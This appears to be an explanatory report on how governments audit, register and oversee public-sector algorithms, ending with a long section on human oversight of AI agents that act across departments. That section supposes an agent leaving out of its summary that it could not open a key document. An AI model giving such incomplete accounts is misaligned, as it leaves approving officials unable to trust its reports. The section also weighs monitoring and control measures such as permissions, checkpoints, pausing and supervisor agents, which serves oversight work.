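Four years later, the court found a similar gap in another police system, a profiling tool called iTrechter. The court's answers to members of parliament appear in the lower house's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The police had not carried out a data protection assessment or taken any measures against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts one group at a disadvantage. For about half of the profiles the court examined, they had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

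The police had some safeguards. They justified the characteristics in each profile with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, and a public prosecutor reviewed the justifications. This kind of review can check whether a profile has a sensible purpose, but it can't show whom the profile selects in practice unless someone counts the people selected.

Audits can find faults, but the court examines few systems. Its annual audit covers three algorithms a year, according to a letter from the Dutch interior ministry, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In 2024, 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems to the court that they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024).

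An oversight body doesn't need to check every system if it chooses the riskiest ones and other bodies look at the rest. But serious faults can remain in systems that greatly affect people. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (February 2026) reported errors in the tools the Dutch probation service used to judge whether prisoners were likely to reoffend.

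The court noted in 2022 that switching a system off also has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### How complete the registers are

The Dutch algorithm register opened in early 2022 and held 675 entries on 1 January 2025. It had 1,034 by July 2025 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

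The Dutch algorithm register has grown rapidly, but in July 2025 the country's data protection authority reported that more than half of municipalities and over three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had no entries. Only 5% of the registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025).

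By June 2026, at least 120 of the 342 municipalities still had no entries. Amsterdam had 69, Rotterdam 28 and Maastricht none. A small municipality may have little to register, but the differences between cities probably reflect both how much software they use and how willing they are to register it.

Central government has been slow in places too. In 2025 the Dutch finance ministry reported that the tax administration had dealt with 39 of the 84 algorithms in one of its registration categories. The benefits service, which now handles the childcare benefit behind the earlier scandal, was due to register its algorithms in 2026, a year after the tax and customs services.

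The Dutch data protection authority wants a legal duty to register. In September 2025 the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations decided against one for now, preferring to develop standards that auditors could check. It also asked the government's internal auditors to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

Checking how complete a register is requires a list of systems from another source. For example, auditors could find 50 systems in contracts and budgets and look each one up in the register. If 20 were there, the register would hold roughly 40% of the systems that appear in contracts and budgets.

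The United Kingdom started more slowly. It published its standard for recording algorithmic tools in November 2021, but in 2024 it had added only two records by November, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible at the time, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent".

Progress was faster after that. The total passed 70 in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. *Designing transparency for government AI* gives 125 for early 2026, and Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later collected 136 records from 73 public bodies.

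By the end of 2025, British government departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. The Government Digital Service says this gives "a full picture" of central government services. But the exercise left out arm's-length bodies, the public agencies that run many of those services, as well as any tool that departments had missed or introduced after March.

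Nobody in the British government can easily check which AI tools are missing from the published records. When asked how many AI tools central government was using, the minister Murray (2026) replied in *Government Departments* that no single reporting mechanism counts them all. He added that the duty to publish comes from policy, not legislation. The government enforces it through spending controls, under which a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. This gives the duty some force, but a team that adds an AI feature to software it already pays for may never have to ask for money.

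The total is also a poor guide to how much the public has learned about important decisions. In the British register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, a mortgage calculator counts as one record, and so does a model that assesses the fraud risk of advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The difference in totals doesn't mean that the Dutch government uses ten times as many algorithms as the British, since the Dutch register includes hundreds of entries from municipalities.

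### Countries with less capacity

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, observed in February 2026 that smaller organisations often lag behind on these checks because they have little capacity left to control the technology they adopt. UNDP's Asia-Pacific team raises a similar objection at the national level, arguing that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles rely on skills and institutions that many governments don't have.

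The OECD's figures partly support this. Of the six countries applying to join the OECD that answered the questions about internal controls, only Peru reported any of the three checks, and it had only a review committee. None of the six had an open register. But Chile reported all three checks, while three richer countries, Denmark, Finland and New Zealand, reported none. So a lack of money or expertise is only part of the explanation, and some governments that could afford these checks have not made them a priority.

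Brazil, a middle-income country, also uses AI to monitor its own government. Its Alice system searches public procurement for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and prompted 203 audits of contracts worth €4.15 billion. The OECD reports that it cut the time to process an audit from 400 days to eight. Auditors investigate the possible faults that Alice finds in contracts, so families do not lose money when it raises a false alarm.

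No low-income country took part in the survey, so it is little help in judging the places UNDP worries about most. UNDP's own work suggests what happens there. In many countries, AI reaches ministries through vendors, software platforms and employees' everyday use before anyone can govern or evaluate it. UNDP's support in Rwanda showed a need for clearer coordination over who deals with AI risks. In Trinidad and Tobago, procurement emerged as a practical way to steer adoption.

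This strengthens UNDP's case against waiting for perfect rules, since a government that waits may get AI anyway, but it doesn't show that these governments can do without checks. Some checks need little technical expertise. For example, an official who knows the benefit rules well, but not how the software works, could review 500 randomly chosen benefit decisions and discover that a system was refusing far too many people. At 15 minutes per decision, the review would take 125 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work.

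Governments need more expertise to find out why a system is failing, or to write a contract that obliges the vendor to fix it. UNDP dismisses most AI training for governments as shallow awareness-raising. Its *AI Empowerment Programme for Civil Servants* covers AI basics, examples from public services, ethics and regulation, and AI governance. It also trains local trainers so that teaching can continue without UNDP. A separate UNDP initiative supports more than 60 projects in over 40 countries. In Ghana and Zimbabwe, this initiative combined advice on national strategies with practical training for officials.

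UNDP describes what these training programmes teach and where they run, but not whether officials make better decisions about AI afterwards. It could test this fairly cheaply by having officials review a vendor's proposal with several serious flaws before the course and a different flawed proposal after it, and counting how many flaws they find each time.

The UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration wants a central supervisory body to train public servants, and experienced audit offices to help less advanced ones. But only seven of the 36 OECD countries reported that their national audit office audits AI in government, so there are few experienced offices to learn from. Brazil and Peru also reported such audits, so some of the most useful help may come from countries that are not rich.

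### The UN's own pilots

UN agencies have had trouble with AI in their own work. Smith (2026) reported in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*, for the development news service Devex, that they had more than 700 pilot projects in 2024 and 2025. These were organisation-wide initiatives, not employees' individual use of chatbots. Sameer Chauhan, who directs the UN International Computing Centre, told Smith that few pilots come to fruition and that "very few end up achieving the outcomes we thought they would".

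Chauhan's centre provides technology to many UN agencies, so he is well placed to judge, but his assessment is an impression rather than a count. He doesn't say how many pilots failed, or whether they failed because the software was poor, the money ran out or nobody needed the tool. The OECD sees a similar pattern in governments, where a lack of measurement contributes to many pilots having little prospect of expansion.

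Agencies are under pressure to try AI anyway, because their budgets are falling and staff ask for new tools or experiment without permission. UNDP offers its own employees a self-paced course that takes a few hours, which sounds closer to the awareness-raising it criticises than to the training it recommends for governments.

Some of these projects affect people who have few alternatives. The World Food Programme is working with a service that uses aid recipients' photographs to find their records. Magan Naidoo, the programme's chief data officer, expects this to make collecting aid quicker and more dignified, and to free some money for other purposes. But a wrong match could delay someone's food, and a hungry person at a distribution site is in a weak position to contest it. At the UN Refugee Agency, the data scientist Rebeca Moreno Jiménez was at first reluctant to use AI on people because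 the agency holds sensitive information about persecuted groups.

There are also signs that agencies follow their own advice on participation. Staff at one agency are designing a translation tool with refugees who speak a minority language for which little data exists. The refugees can recognise bad translations that the developers would miss.

A high failure rate among pilots is not necessarily a bad sign, because a project that ends early does less harm than a faulty system that stays in use. Moreno Jiménez says that testing tools in a closed environment, or sandbox, produces evidence about why projects fail. UNDP's Asia-Pacific team tells governments to publish their failures as well as their successes. A ministry with little money and few specialists could learn a lot from a list of the UN's 700 pilots that explained why most went no further.

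## Whether people can oversee AI agents that act for a government

Most of the checks that governments have been slow to adopt suit software that produces one result at a time, such as a score or a draft letter, which an official can read before anything happens. An AI agent may respond to one request with a series of actions, often in different departments' systems, and it can finish before an official has read about the first one.

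Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a day and each leads to 12 actions, such as looking up a record, changing it or sending a letter. If officials spent two minutes checking each action, the checks would take 4,000 hours a day, the work of about 570 people on seven-hour days. The agent would also have to wait after every action, so residents would lose most of the benefit of its speed.

Checking actions separately can also give a misleading picture of how well the agent works. If it gets each action right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 11% of requests will contain at least one error. Some mistakes appear only when someone looks at the actions together. For example, when a family moves, the agent may need to close a benefit claim in one district and open another elsewhere. If it closes the old claim but fails to open the new one, the family has no income, yet an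 official who saw only the closure would have had no reason to reject it.

Some actions are also hard to undo. If a letter about someone's debts goes to the wrong address, the department can quickly correct the address, but a stranger may already have opened the letter.

### The OECD's working group

In September 2026 officials from several governments published a joint statement on these problems. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act. It takes its definition from the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). That paper distinguishes single AI agents from "agentic AI", which generally means several agents that coordinate to break down tasks and pursue complex goals over long periods. A person sets the goal and the boundaries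 but doesn't direct each step.

The definition includes working "with minimal human supervision", which fits badly with the advice that AI should support officials without replacing them. But the definition describes what these systems are designed to do, and a government could still supervise them more closely.

The working group thinks agents could bring "real value" to public services, which people expect to be fast, simple and responsive. But it thinks the technology is developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe, secure and trustworthy. It doesn't expect agents to develop in the same way in every country, because laws, administrative traditions and technical capacities differ. According to its disclaimer, the statement gives the authors' own views, which don't necessarily reflect those of the OECD or its member countries.

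*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) summarises interviews with 25 organisations in 11 countries, including AI developers, companies, public bodies and universities. The full results are in the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026). None of the organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for structured tasks where staff could check the results and errors were limited or reversible. Many had checkpoints where the agent had to stop until a person reviewed its work. The organisations were describing their own practices, and careless ones may have been less willing to talk.

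Existing rules may not help people much in overseeing AI agents. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven laws and policy frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the OECD's Recommendation on AI, and argues that they misdescribe how agents work. An agency could therefore follow the rules and still make the design choices that lead to harm. For instance, a rule about who approves a "decision" might not cover an agent's permission to change a database, even if that change later causes another department to stop a payment.

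### A change of address

Kowalczyk's *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users* describes a test agent for GOV.UK, the British government's website. The agent has a map of public services and chooses which ones to offer. Moving house is a good test case because many departments need to know about it. If someone has just moved and doesn't know what to do, the agent could update their address across government and then list other tasks, such as registering to vote. Some of the services it would need don't exist yet, and the team is still studying where the agent makes mistakes. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* (2025) gives late 2027 as the earliest date for a national launch.

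A simpler, imaginary version might cover tax, benefits and driving licences:

| Step | Who decides | What the agency logs | How staff reverse an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity and the new address | Agent alone | The check and the address entered | Nothing has changed yet |
| List the planned changes | Resident confirms | The exact list and the resident's answer | Resident edits or cancels the list |
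| Change the tax address | Agent alone | Old and new addresses, with the time | Restore the address and resend letters |
| Change the licence address and order a new card | Agent alone, after a day's delay | Both addresses and the card order | Restore the address and cancel the card |
| Change the benefit address | Agent alone | Both addresses and any recalculation that follows | Restore the address and check what relied on it |
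| Change the benefit payment | Official approves | The facts, rule and amounts, and the official's reasons | Restore the payment and pay any arrears |

In this design, the resident approves most of the changes. Residents know their new address better than any official does, but they can't easily judge whether the move affects a benefit, and the "resident" might be a fraudster trying to obtain someone else's licence. The agent should therefore send a warning to the phone number already on file and wait a day before ordering the card.

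The resident could cancel during that day. Each department could block the agent from its own records, and the official responsible for the agent could pause it everywhere. Stopping the agent partway through a request could leave the tax office with the new address and the benefits office with the old one, so staff would also need a list of unfinished requests to complete or reverse.

Suppose the resident confirms "Flat 21", but the agent writes "Flat 12" in the benefit record. Another claimant already lives in Flat 12. The benefits software treats the two as a couple and proposes to cut the resident's payment by £90 a week. An official who sees only two claimants at one address might approve the cut. The official could catch the mistake if the screen also showed the address the resident confirmed.

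If the cut goes through, restoring the address won't reinstate the payment, because the benefits office has made a separate decision. Staff can trace the error's effects more easily if all three departments log their changes under the same reference number. But they can't simply return the whole benefit record to its state before the move, because if the resident has since reported a new job, that would erase correct information and might create an overpayment.

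If 5% of the 10,000 daily requests involved a change in payment, and an official spent 15 minutes on each of those, approvals would take 125 hours a day. That is work for about 18 people, compared with the 570 needed to check every action.

### Which controls could work

The main idea behind this design is that the approval an action needs depends on its risk. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency adopted a similar approach in its *Agentic AI addendum*, published in June 2026 as a supplement to the country's technical standard for government AI. Under the addendum, a person should approve sensitive actions beforehand, such as payments, decisions about entitlements and mass notifications. For other actions, staff can either supervise the agent as it works, with the power to pause or override it, or audit it periodically and sample completed actions.

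An agency has to decide which actions are risky before it knows what they will lead to. Changing a flat number looked harmless, but it led to the cut in payment. The agency could reduce this danger by following test requests through every department before launch and recording which other decisions each change triggers.

The official who approves a risky action also depends on what the agent reports. If the agent couldn't open a tenancy agreement and didn't say so in its summary, the official might approve a change without the main piece of evidence.

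The Digital Transformation Agency suggests recording the reasoning that a model writes as it works. The record could help staff find where an agent went wrong, but it is still the model's own account. A safer approval screen would take the facts directly from departments' records and show which documents the agent had opened.

Officials can also become less careful after a long run of good results. Singapore's framework for businesses that use agents warns about automation bias towards systems that have worked well, according to PYMNTS's *Governance Helps Agentic AI Move Faster Inside Companies*.

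Limiting an agent's permissions is probably the most dependable way to prevent the worst errors, because the limits work even when no one is paying attention. The Digital Transformation Agency wants each agent to have its own identity and access only to the information and tools it needs. The address agent could have permission to change addresses but not payments, and the departments' software would refuse any other change, however quickly the agent worked.

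But permissions control the kind of action an agent takes, not whether the action is correct. They would have stopped the agent from cutting the payment itself, but not from writing "Flat 12" in an address field, which it was allowed to do. Tight limits also remove much of the agent's value, since it helps residents mainly by working across departments. Managers who receive complaints about unfinished requests will be tempted to give it more access.

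Auditors could find errors like the wrong flat number by sampling completed cases, as long as they check whole requests. If they checked single actions, they could accurately report that the agent was right 99% of the time, even though something went wrong for 11% of residents.

Sampling comes too late for the people already harmed, however, and it can easily miss rare but serious errors. Suppose the agent wrongly causes a benefit to stop in one request in 10,000, or about one household a day. A random sample of 2,000 requests a month would contain no such case about 82% of the time. Auditors would do better to check a larger share of the requests that affected a payment. Sampling alone would not meet the Australian standard, which also requires agencies to have a person in or on the loop.

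Agencies can also name an official who is responsible for the agent. Under the Australian standard, agencies "must" make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, even those it makes over several steps without help, although the Digital Transformation Agency describes the standard as best-practice guidance. Naming an official gives residents someone to complain to and makes it harder for departments to blame one another.

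This arrangement could also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The official might take the blame for thousands of actions that nobody had time to review, even though a supplier built the model and other departments wrote the rules. It would be fairer to choose someone senior enough to refuse to launch the agent, see every department's logs and stop the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) expects authorised staff to be able to pause or stop an agent, but staff might hesitate to do so if managers judged them on how many requests the agent completed.

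Responsibility can also become unclear among the agents if several work on one request. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the example of a supervisor agent that monitors each step, pauses for required approvals, and reverses actions or shuts the system down when something crosses a set limit. For a change of address, such an agent could also check whether the benefit record matches what the resident confirmed. The supervisor agent could itself make mistakes, so the named official would still need to see the logs.

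### Government pilots in 2026

Ukraine has one of the clearest examples of an agent in public use. Diia.AI, part of the government's online services platform, began by issuing income certificates through a chat. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used it and it had issued over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. At most about 3% of users had therefore received a certificate.

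In May the government added Diia.AI to its mobile app, where it can issue residency certificates and notify people of traffic fines. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) describes it as an open beta, a public test of unfinished software. Diia.AI passed one million users within a week of a launch, according to the Kyiv Independent's *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*. This was probably the mobile launch, since the total in March was much lower.

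These figures show that people want to try the service, but they don't measure how often it makes mistakes. Its tasks are also fairly safe. A certificate mostly repeats what is already in a government record, and when Diia.AI reports a fine, it sends a payment link and the person makes the payment. A mistake in changing someone's benefit would be harder to notice and correct.

Britain has published more about how it tests its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions but doesn't act for people. In a four-week trial in the government's app, 641 people had access to it and asked 2,670 questions, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). For a separate web pilot, staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. To evaluate an agent by hand, they would also have to check what it had changed in each department's records.

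The government is working with Anthropic, which supplies the AI model, on an agent for jobseekers. They plan to test it in phases, and users will be able to opt out or control what it remembers.

In another British trial, AI found more than 1,300 security flaws in government systems across 18 departments, as iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* reported in December 2026. This is useful work, but staff can check a reported flaw before they change anything. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether they could oversee an agent that changes people's tax or benefit records.

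A pilot of the address agent could provide better evidence if staff reported the share of requests with an error, how long they took to notice each error, and how many errors they fully reversed. Staff could also plant wrong changes in test records to see whether the approving officials caught them.

Governments will also have to deal with agents they don't run. *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) notes that people already paste links to government pages into ChatGPT and ask it to explain procedures or carry them out. No official can pause a resident's private agent or inspect all its logs. But a government can decide which changes its own systems accept, when the resident must confirm them, and how long to wait before acting on them. A day's delay before posting a new driving licence would give time to catch a mistake, whether it came from the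 government's agent, the resident's agent or the resident.
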